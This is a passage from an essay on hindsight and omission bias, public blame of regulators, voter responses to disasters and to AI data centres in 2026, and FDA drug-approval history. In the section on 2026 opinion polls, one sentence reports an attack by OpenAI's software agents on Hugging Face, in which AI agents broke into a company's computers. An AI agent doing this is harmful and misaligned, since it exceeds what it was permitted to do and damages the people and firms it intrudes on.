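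Twenty-five students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, and six (24 percent) voted to hire an operator. Another 26 heard nearly identical evidence as jurors, but were also told that the city had decided against an operator and that a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to go by the information available when the city made its choice, and 15 (58 percent) found the city liable. In a third group, whom the judge also warned about hindsight, 56 percent found the city liable.

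Most of the jurors thus condemned a choice that three-quarters of the planners would have made. Kamin and Rachlinski attribute the gap to hindsight bias but accept that a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Planners who voted to hire put the yearly chance of a flood at 16 percent on average, and jurors who found the city liable put it at 18 percent. Planners who voted against hiring and jurors who found the city not liable both put it at about 7 percent. These figures leave room for another explanation, that some jurors first decided the city should pay and then picked a probability to match.

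The planners may also have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people might underestimate the risk of accidents that have not happened yet. In that case, the jurors could have been closer to the truth, and a city that hired an operator because it expected to face them would not be overspending. The experiment shows that planners and jurors apply different standards to the same evidence, but it does not establish which standard is better.

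The effect also appears when nobody has been hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 study by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults on jury duty considered a lawsuit against police officers over a possibly illegal search. The legality of a search doesn't depend on what the police find, yet both groups were more sympathetic to the person searched when the police had found nothing.

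Training seems to offer little protection against hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement, including hindsight bias. In the hindsight test, the judges read about a lawsuit, learned one of three possible outcomes of the appeal, and said which outcome had been most likely. All five errors had a significant effect on the judges. They seemed less prone than laypeople to two of the errors, but not to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan also found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence. Of the people in these experiments, judges are the most like regulators, because their job requires them to evaluate other people's decisions by a stated rule.

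### Harm from acting and harm from refusing

Hindsight bias and outcome bias don't by themselves favour refusal. The Friedmans' argument holds only if people also judge harm from inaction less harshly than harm from action, or don't see it.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested the first of these in 1990, in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*. They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 on average, as though one death from the vaccine were as bad as two from the flu. People were also reluctant when they imagined being policymakers deciding for many children.

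In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated another well-known test of omission bias with 313 people. In the test, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's food. He either recommends the dish or says nothing while the opponent orders it. People judged him more harshly when they read that he had recommended it. The replication therefore found the bias again, with an effect size of about 0.45, less than half that of the outcome bias in the physician's bypass case.

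Decision-makers can be blamed for failing to act. In the flood experiment, most jurors found the city liable even though it had only failed to hire someone. The flood was visible to everyone, but an experiment on mistaken refusals has to tell people what benefits they missed.

Baron and Hershey had forty students rate other people's decisions about gambles on a scale from 30 to −30. In one set of cases, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. If he took the gamble, his decision scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, it scored 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when he learned that it would have won. Across four such sets, the gamble's result changed the rating by an average of 9.9 points when the person took the gamble and 5.0 when the person turned it down, although the possible winnings were the same.

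So the students did rate people lower for a missed gain, but only by about half as much as for a real loss. If the public weighed a regulator's mistakes the same way, and the stakes were equal, then under the expected-blame rule she would approve only when the chance of harm was below 33 percent, rather than below 50 percent. Ratings of a stranger's bet are weak evidence for that figure, but they do suggest that fully publicizing lost benefits would shrink the imbalance without removing it. Baron and Hershey also note that in medicine people usually never learn what would have happened under the other choice, so the real imbalance is probably larger. A more direct experiment would have people rate a regulator who refused a drug, and then tell some of them how many patients the drug would have saved.

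### Blame for machines and for people

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame when a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine.

In 2025 McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared accidents caused by human drivers with identical accidents caused by self-driving cars. People blamed human drivers more than they blamed the users of self-driving cars. The less the human had to do with the accident, the more people blamed the manufacturer and its executives. A similar comparison of human and robot soldiers showed the same pattern.

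Both experiments suggest that machines don't simply attract more blame than humans. If blame shifts to the manufacturer as machines take over more of the work, firms will face pressure first and may respond without waiting for a new law.

In their opinion piece *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) draw on the 2025 experiments and other work to argue that public anger at AI systems is useful information, even though a machine cannot be morally responsible. They say that people who complain that they can't understand a system are pointing to a lack of transparency, people who complain that they couldn't overrule it are pointing to a loss of human control, and people who call it unethical are objecting that it has broken a shared norm. The piece reports no experiment of its own.

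Its opening example is a lawsuit filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that the company used an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate to refuse care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth says human reviewers made all the decisions and used the algorithm only as a guide. If the families are right, the refusals were mistakes, and their victims were easy to identify because a physician had already recorded what care each patient should receive. No such record exists for patients who might have benefited from an unapproved drug.

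### When a bad result is fair evidence

Outside the laboratory, it's often reasonable to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey point out that the result may reveal something the decision-maker knew and the critic does not. In an earlier study they discuss, nurses read about a colleague who left a patient's bed rail down, and judged the colleague more harshly if the patient fell out of bed. The harsher judgment may have been reasonable rather than outcome bias, because a fall suggests that the patient was restless, and the colleague might have noticed that.

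Suppose an agency has careful and careless reviewers, and each group approves the same number of products. Five percent of the products that careful reviewers approve turn out to be harmful, compared with 20 percent for careless reviewers. An outsider who learns only that an approved product was harmful should put the chance that the reviewer was careless at 80 percent. If the outsider can read everything the reviewer knew and finds the reasoning sound, the result should not change the outsider's judgment of the reviewer. Baron and Hershey's experiments tried to create this second situation by telling people that they had all the relevant information.

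A legislative hearing falls between the two. The committee can read the file, but the reviewer may have ignored doubts that the file doesn't record. Baron and Hershey say that results are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people evaluating them. This supports some of the blame officials receive for harmful approvals. By the same reasoning, a mistaken refusal would also be evidence that the reviewer was careless, if anyone found out about it.

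People may also learn about the risk itself from a bad result. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, that person may properly put the Gurkhas' chances above 50 percent. Similarly, a regulator can learn a great deal from the first serious accident with a new technology, but much less from an accident in line with a well-established failure rate.

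Most participants in these experiments were students or paid online participants. They judged short cases and had nothing at stake. Legislators and regulators have more experience and more time, but they also have careers to protect. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. They also cite research on professionals with real stakes, which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it provided almost no evidence about whether the strategy was sound.

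## Elections and surveys: what voters punish and reward

Unlike the people in those experiments, voters have power over the officials they judge. Natural disasters offer a way to study how voters use that power, because politicians don't cause hurricanes but do decide how much to spend before and after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US federal spending on relief, which compensates for losses after a disaster, with spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, which reduces losses from the next one.

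### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra compared spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up what each county had received in the three years before an election and checked whether the president's party then did unusually well there. They compared each county with itself to remove lasting differences, such as being on a stormy coast, and adjusted for each election to remove national swings. They also controlled for disaster damage.

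Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. At the average rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The government's budget also favored relief, which received an average of $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

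Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness from the damage counties suffered later. Spending 1 percent more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1 percent saved about $49.4 million and cost about $6.7 million, or $7.37 saved for each dollar spent. The protection also lasts beyond one cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it declines by 6 percent a year and discounted future savings by 4 percent a year, which makes each cycle's saving worth about a third less than the one before. Adding up all the cycles gives about $15 saved for each dollar spent.

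That figure is uncertain, with a range of about $3 to $27 based on its standard error. It is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, so if the government picked the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less.

Healy and Malhotra's further tests only partly support the obvious explanation for the voting pattern, that people notice a relief cheque but not a flood that was prevented. Payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Cleared streets are easy to see, so voters may have been responding to the money more than to visible action. Large preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, earned no more votes than small ones. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward such payments.

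A later study in *Political Behavior* traced opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information, or to misconceptions about how preparedness compares with relief, rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). This suggests that publicity could help. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants for a well-publicised preparedness programme called Project Impact. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in those counties than elsewhere, but Healy and Malhotra could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained this.

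### Too little before, too much after

A politician who passes a safety rule that prevents an accident has no accident to point to, while the firms that must follow the rule know what it costs them. This is one reason to think, as the Econlib reader suggested, that governments regulate too little, at least until something goes wrong.

Healy and Malhotra offer stronger evidence that the government does too little to prevent disasters than that it overreacts after them. Counties that had suffered more damage did not get significantly more preparedness spending. Between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 a person, while preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The government usually responded to disasters by compensating victims and did little extra to prevent the next one.

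The exceptions followed unusually famous disasters. After the attacks of September 2001, the government spent heavily on airline security. Healy and Malhotra suggest it may have spent too much, though they did not estimate the benefits. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had called the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" months before Katrina. The measure's supporters cited the hurricane on the ballot, and 64 percent of voters approved it, including 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not directly benefit. The vote is hard to call an overreaction, because Katrina seems to have made voters take an existing warning seriously.

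Even in New Orleans, attention to flood protection did not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of that drop occurred because the later survey asked for one priority instead of two, and Congress had also put $3.6 billion into levees and other flood control in the meantime. But attention had also faded after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The government began a flood protection project after that storm and was due to complete it in 1978, but it was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

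A regulatory ratchet would need something to keep the response going after the public loses interest. Rules could outlast public concern even where spending does not, because a law normally stays in force until somebody repeals it, while a levee needs new money every year.

### Bad performance and the wrong culprit

Nielsen and Moynihan found that elected officials blamed bureaucrats for poor results more readily than they credited them for good ones, but the evidence on voters is less one-sided. Healy and Malhotra cite Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods. In Healy and Malhotra's own estimate, damage also hurts incumbents, but the effect is too weak to distinguish from zero, while voters clearly reward relief. Voters in these elections therefore responded more to relief than to the disaster itself.

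Whether voters punish poor performance can also depend on publicity. Healy and Malhotra describe a 2007 study by Christopher Berry and William Howell, who found that voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, but only when the media had made education an issue. A fair comparison of reactions to good and bad performance would require equally large successes and failures by the same public body. None of this evidence meets that standard, and storm damage doesn't measure performance.

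Voters sometimes identify the right official. They did not significantly reward state governors for federal relief, which suggests that they knew who had paid for it. After Hurricane Katrina, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that early coverage of the bungled rescue effort had already settled voters' opinions, although a war and a financial crisis also hurt the party in those years. Malhotra and Kuo found that party loyalty biased whom people blamed for the handling of the hurricane.

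### Opinion on AI during a year of incidents

The best way to measure how an AI incident affects opinion would be to show an account of it to a random half of survey respondents, ask everyone about regulation, and ask again months later. The main American polls of 2026 instead tracked opinion over a period that included both an election campaign and AI incidents, such as the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's software agents. Many of the polls' questions were about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

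Opinion moved a long way during the year. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a data centre within three miles of the respondent's home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. The figures in Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) show the public souring on every effect the centre asked about:

| Share of US adults who say data centres are mostly bad for... | January 2026 | August 2026 |
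|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

An AI agent breaking into a company's computers doesn't affect local tax revenue. The incident may have spread a general dislike of AI to everything connected with it, but the campaign could have done the same. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, with Democrats accounting for much of the rise. These trends can't isolate the effect of an incident or show how long it lasted. Personal exposure doesn't explain them well either, since Pew found that people living near a data centre had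 much the same views as everyone else.

Some poll answers suggest that people consider what they would lose by stopping AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But only 29 percent of them would support a data centre within 10 miles of home, and 40 percent would oppose one. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026) reports a similar split among all voters. In that poll, 71 percent opposed data centres in their own area, while 52 percent favoured them in remote places.

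This differs from the Friedmans' account of mistaken refusals, in which people don't know what they have lost. Many of these voters seem to accept that data centres are useful but want them built near somebody else. A town that refuses one can expect it to go elsewhere, so its voters have little reason to count any lost benefit. If every town refused, the loss could be large, and no single town would be responsible for it.

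### What the 2026 exit polls asked

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Many commentators quoted the combined 56 percent.

Published accounts describe the subject of the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write "data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses "AI data centers". A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), uses "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI. According to the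 Wikipedia article *2026 United States elections*, NBC, CBS, Fox and three other news organisations arranged to share a single voter survey that year, so agreement between the networks is not independent confirmation.

The question also let voters call any number of issues important. In early results, roughly nine in ten said that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When the pollsters asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first. The early NBC results reproduced in *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, from the Romanian news site Gândul, list six choices: the economy, the state of democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and climate. AI couldn't have come first because it wasn't an option.

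A separate poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, did offer AI as an option. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the firm's founder as saying that AI came last, with 1 percent naming it as what drove their vote. The two results are compatible, since an issue can matter to most voters and come first for almost none. But they don't support the subheading of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which claims that a majority called data centres "a top issue". *Fox News Voter Poll* (Blanton and Balara, 2026) attributes the Democratic win to the economy, inflation, tariffs and the war with Iran.

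An August survey of 1,000 adults, described by its researchers in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, gives better evidence of what voters meant. Sixty-five percent opposed data centres in their community. When people explained their views in their own words, environmental harm came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent, distrust of AI or its industry in 13 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. The safety risks that concern AI researchers were at most part of that 13 percent. Still, voters connect the two issues. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters opposed local data centres, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to them.

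Local ballots measured opposition to data centres more directly. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports 41 local measures to restrict them, and voters sided against the industry in 40. More than half were in Ohio. The votes show whether people wanted data centres nearby, but only in places where the issue had already reached the ballot, and they don't show what rules people wanted for AI models.

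It is also unclear how many votes for Congress the issue changed. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters may adopt the positions of candidates they already like. In the exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

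### From polls to laws

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters appear to have given lawmakers "a mandate to address AI policy", and cites the NBC figure. A legislator who already wants safety audits of AI models can use the poll to justify a bill, even if the voters who answered it wanted cheaper electricity rather than audits.

Crowell & Moring date the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of frontier AI, to June 2026, so neither the Hugging Face attack in July nor the November election can have prompted its introduction. Both could still affect its chances of passing. Even when a bill follows a rise in public concern, legislators and the public may have been reacting separately to the same event. To show that public opinion influenced legislators, a researcher would need to compare legislators who had similar views beforehand but whose voters'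 opinions then shifted by different amounts.

Politicians also respond to blame they expect. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some. Abbott reversed his position before any voter had punished him, a clear case of what Weaver called jumping on the bandwagon. He then lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium, in an election where only 38 percent of voters approved of his party's president.

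## Drug approval: statistical studies of a regulator under blame

Unelected officials make most decisions about risky products. The FDA is the best-documented case. Every drug application has a submission date and a decision date, and for fifty years researchers have compared those dates with changes in the law, staffing and who was complaining.

Congress required a safety review in 1938 after the sulfanilamide deaths, and proof of effectiveness in 1962 after thalidomide. Thalidomide did more harm in the United States than the story of Frances Kelsey's caution suggests. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that about 1,200 physicians received more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use. Some 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had received it this way early in pregnancy. Doctors had no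 legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The 1962 law required firms to submit their plans for human tests to the FDA and set rules on patient consent, so part of it did address the danger thalidomide had exposed.

The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages of paperwork for a product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The law can't explain all of this growth, since Congress passed it only in October 1962 and the products were very different.

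### Counting the missing drugs

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost. An average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient came onto the American market from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman assumed that firms want more drugs on the market when prescriptions and spending on doctors are rising. Each year they close part of the gap between the number of drugs they want, N*, and the number already developed, N:

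new drugs this year = k(N* − N).

Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and estimated k at about two thirds. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than appeared. It also accounted for the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so it had already allowed for FDA officials' later objection that the decline began before 1962.

Fifteen yearly observations are not many for a forecast eight years ahead, and the method attributes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide could have frightened firms into dropping doubtful drugs even if Congress had done nothing. Peltzman's comparison with Britain makes this less likely. America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Thalidomide had been on general sale in Britain, so fear alone should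 have reduced British introductions at least as much.

Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped once they had tried it. It hardly did. He valued the missing drugs by what buyers would have paid for them above their price, and arrived at these annual figures for around 1970:

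| Effect of the 1962 law | Value to patients |
|---|---|
| Useful new drugs that never appeared | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Weaker price competition from new drugs | Loss of about $50 million |
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $56–139 million |

The gain depends on how quickly doctors abandon drugs that don't work. Peltzman estimated that the net loss equaled a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

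This calculation relies on doctors learning which drugs work. Some of Peltzman's evidence also counts against the claim that the law failed to screen out bad ones. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to identify drugs whose effectiveness or value for money looked doubtful, and found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 among 94 from 1964–70. He considered the difference too uncertain statistically and argued that little money was at stake anyway. California's list of drugs eligible for public reimbursement suggested the opposite trend, since it included 43 percent of the older drugs but 29 percent of the newer ones.

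The figures also leave out safety. In a longer study, Peltzman weighed the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major medical advances, and concluded that the country should accept more risk. As Seidman points out, that comparison is highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

In 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings that his staff saw as a chance to refute Peltzman and Friedman. FDA witnesses testified that the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the agency's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a decline. Nelson challenged him to name one significant drug that Americans were being denied. Peltzman, an economist, wouldn't rate individual drugs, and Nelson told him he had no case. But much of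 the loss Peltzman was trying to measure came from drugs that no company had developed, which nobody could have named.

Friedman used Peltzman's work to support his argument about timid officials, but it does not test that argument. Peltzman measured the effect of a law that made testing more expensive, which would have led firms to abandon drugs even if no reviewer had been timid.

### Where Schmidt's remark comes from

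Alexander Schmidt's complaint that Congress never investigated a failure to approve a drug is better evidence about fear of blame. Seidman traces it to page 207 of the record of joint Senate hearings. The catalogue entry for the U.S. Senate's *Regulation of new drug R. & D* (1975) dates the hearings to 25 and 27 September 1974. Schmidt then warned that the pressure on the FDA to disapprove new drugs would continue until Congress gained some perspective.

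Critics were attacking him at the time for approving too many drugs. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA had approved no new drugs for heart disease. Several employees told Seidman that one official had been able to block such drugs, a man who distrusted whatever drug companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. When managers reorganised the agency and approvals resumed, associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said that the public's protectors were being removed. Eleven FDA scientists then complained to Congress that their superiors harassed them whenever they questioned a drug.

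A 700-page government report in 1977 confirmed that managers had set out to "neutralize" some reviewers, at times by unlawful methods. It also found that the drug industry did not control the agency, and that the managers had acted on their own belief that reviewers were too hostile to industry. The episode supports Schmidt, because speeding up approvals drew the investigations. It gives less support to the theory that fear causes delay, because the official who held up the heart drugs seems to have acted from conviction.

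Schmidt's remark needed qualifying even in 1974. Seidman notes that congressional interest had probably helped win approval for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. At the same hearings where Schmidt spoke, Senator Edward Kennedy questioned the FDA's head of drugs about medicines on sale abroad but not in America, and the official conceded that some offered potential gains.

One drug in that debate was practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain that Peltzman had mentioned to Nelson's committee. It later turned out to cause serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Crediting the FDA with wisdom for not having approved it would be outcome bias, unless its reviewers had some reason at the time to suspect the damage.

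Schmidt's point about approvals still holds. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, despite doubts among its own staff and outside advisers. Two congressional committees investigated jointly and published a critical report in December 2022, according to a federal inspector general's review, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. His point about refusals began to look outdated in the 1980s, when Congress came under pressure from people who were dying while the FDA deliberated.

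Officials can also share the blame by taking outside advice. One told a researcher around 1970 that such advice was "a means of widening the base of decision-making" and so of broadening responsibility. In *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, Cohrssen and Miller (2016) accused the agency of using advisory panels as "cover" (Miller is the physician who reviewed human insulin). Panels can both improve decisions and spread the blame for them, so holding more panels is weak evidence of either motive.

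### Patients who knew what they were missing

People with AIDS in the 1980s were an exception to Friedman's assumption that the victims of delay don't know who they are. They knew their diagnosis and which drugs companies were testing, and they had little time. Activists stormed the FDA's headquarters, and Vice President George H. W. Bush set up a committee on the approval of drugs for cancer and AIDS. Patients told the committee that they were willing to accept greater risks.

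Carpenter replied to Friedman that although nobody can say which patient a delayed drug would have saved, people with the same disease can organise and journalists can interview them, so delay harms the agency too.

A simplified version of his idea shows how this affects timing. Suppose the blame a reviewer can expect from a harmful approval falls from 100 units to 100e^(−t/10) units after she studies the drug for t months. Another month of study then removes about 10e^(−t/10) units. If complaints about delay add 2 units of blame a month, she should approve when 10e^(−t/10) has fallen to 2, which takes about 16 months. If they add 5 units a month, she should approve after about 7 months. If nobody complains, she has no reason to stop studying the drug, which is close to Friedman's account.

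Carpenter tested the idea in 2002 by comparing how long the FDA took to review drugs for different diseases, controlling for many clinical factors. Reviews were shorter when the richest organisation representing a disease had more money and when the disease got more media coverage. Review times also varied with the number of patient groups, though an extra group did not always mean a faster decision. Changes in the party or ideology of the president, the congressional majority or the oversight committees made no apparent difference.

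A rich patient group may exist because a disease is deadly and common, which is also a good reason to hurry. Controlling for clinical factors reduces this confounding but can't remove it entirely. If the finding is right, Friedman's argument holds only for some patients. People with a well-publicised disease can get the agency blamed for delay, while people with an obscure one still depend on the reviewer's conscience. An agency could be too quick with the first group and too slow with the second, and its average speed would show neither mistake.

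Patients had a larger effect through Congress. Between 1980 and 1992, review and approval took about two and a half years on average (Olson 2002, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*). Complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug firms led to the 1992 user-fee law, and Congress expected faster decisions in return for the fees.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the user-fee law to 12.9 months between that law and another in 2012, and then to 9.9 months.

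Some of the old delay came from a shortage of reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. At that rate, about 400 more people would account for the whole drop in review time from 26.6 months to 12.9. The amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies. Understaffing is a different explanation from fear of bad publicity, but the two are connected, because Congress provided the money only after patients had made the delays embarrassing.

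### Deadlines and later safety problems

Under the 1992 law, the FDA accepted target dates for its reviews, eventually six months for priority drugs and ten for the rest. The dates made delays visible, so the wish to avoid blame pushed the agency towards approval. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that once a deadline arrives, investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in, and the agency worries mainly about its reputation.

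In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals had clustered in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

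The FDA denied that pressure to meet deadlines was linked to safety problems, as SRA's *Drug Review* reported. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because drugs are seldom withdrawn and a few cases decide the result. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that reviewers take longest over the drugs that worry them most. Those drugs would then cluster before the deadline and cause more safety problems later even if nobody had rushed.

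The finding seems to conflict with Carpenter and Ting's estimates, in which faster reviews were associated with fewer harmful approvals. Both results could hold if extra reviewers make decisions faster and better, while a fixed deadline forces reviewers to decide before they are ready. Carpenter wanted Congress to pay for more staff and stop focusing on speed.

Defenders of the user-fee law cite the rate of withdrawal instead. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that more drugs were withdrawn in the 1990s only because the FDA had approved more, and that the rate didn't rise. But withdrawals are too rare to settle the matter. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian approvals, cites an American rate of 16 in 548, or 2.9 percent. At that rate, about four of every 150 newly approved drugs would be withdrawn, and a rise to seven could easily be due to chance.

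Warnings are more common but slow to appear. According to the 2026 review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed some significant safety action, and only half of new black box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Any study done soon after a reform will therefore make the newest drugs look safer than they are. An agency that fears blame may also delay a warning that amounts to admitting a mistake, in which case blame also affects the count of warnings.

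### After Vioxx

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The Senate held a hearing within two months. If visible harm makes reviewers more cautious, the effect should appear in their decisions over the next few years.

There is some sign that they do. At that time the FDA could answer an application with an "approvable" letter, which told the firm it might get approval if it met further conditions. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, reports that a researcher at Tufts University counted 35 such letters from 2001 to 2004, with an average delay of 20 months before approval. The agency sent 36 between January 2006 and October 2007, a rise from about 9 a year to about 20.

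The later figure includes second and third letters for the same drug, and the two counts may not follow the same rules. The magazine wondered whether the FDA had quietly raised its safety standards or was waiting for the political controversy to pass, either of which would have produced more letters. Such a letter neither approves nor refuses the drug, much like the partial approval in Malladi's model.

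Median review times rose modestly for some drugs. Between 2002–07 and 2007–12, they went from 6 to 9 months for drugs that treat digestive and metabolic disorders and from 10 to 11.4 months for antibacterial drugs. Vioxx was withdrawn partway through the earlier period, so these figures can't show exactly when the slowdown started. The slowdown was small compared with the improvement since 1992, and the overall median after 2012 was the lowest on record.

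The Vioxx case led Congress in 2007 to give the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after a drug is on sale. The idea of a regulatory ratchet predicts this kind of added rule, but the rule does not necessarily delay new drugs, because a regulator that can act on safety problems found after approval has less reason to demand every answer beforehand.

### How strict should a trial be?

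None of these studies establishes how cautious the FDA ought to be. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate it in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). A useless drug will sometimes do well in a trial by luck. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of this, whatever the disease. A stricter standard would also reject more good drugs.

They looked for the standard that minimises the expected harm to patients. In simplified form, with an even chance that the drug works, the quantity to minimise is

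½ · α · A + ½ · β · R,

where α is the chance that a useless drug passes, β is the chance that a working drug fails, A is the harm from approving a useless drug, and R is the harm from rejecting a working one. A consists mainly of side effects. R depends on how much death and disability the disease causes, which they took from a national study of the burden of disease.

A worked example shows how much the answer can move. Take a trial just large enough that, at the usual 2.5 percent standard, a working drug passes 90 percent of the time. The best standard then depends only on R divided by A:

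| Harm from rejecting a working drug, relative to approving a useless one | Best chance of passing a useless drug (α) | Resulting chance of failing a working drug (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 18% | 1% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| One third as large | 2.5% | 10% |
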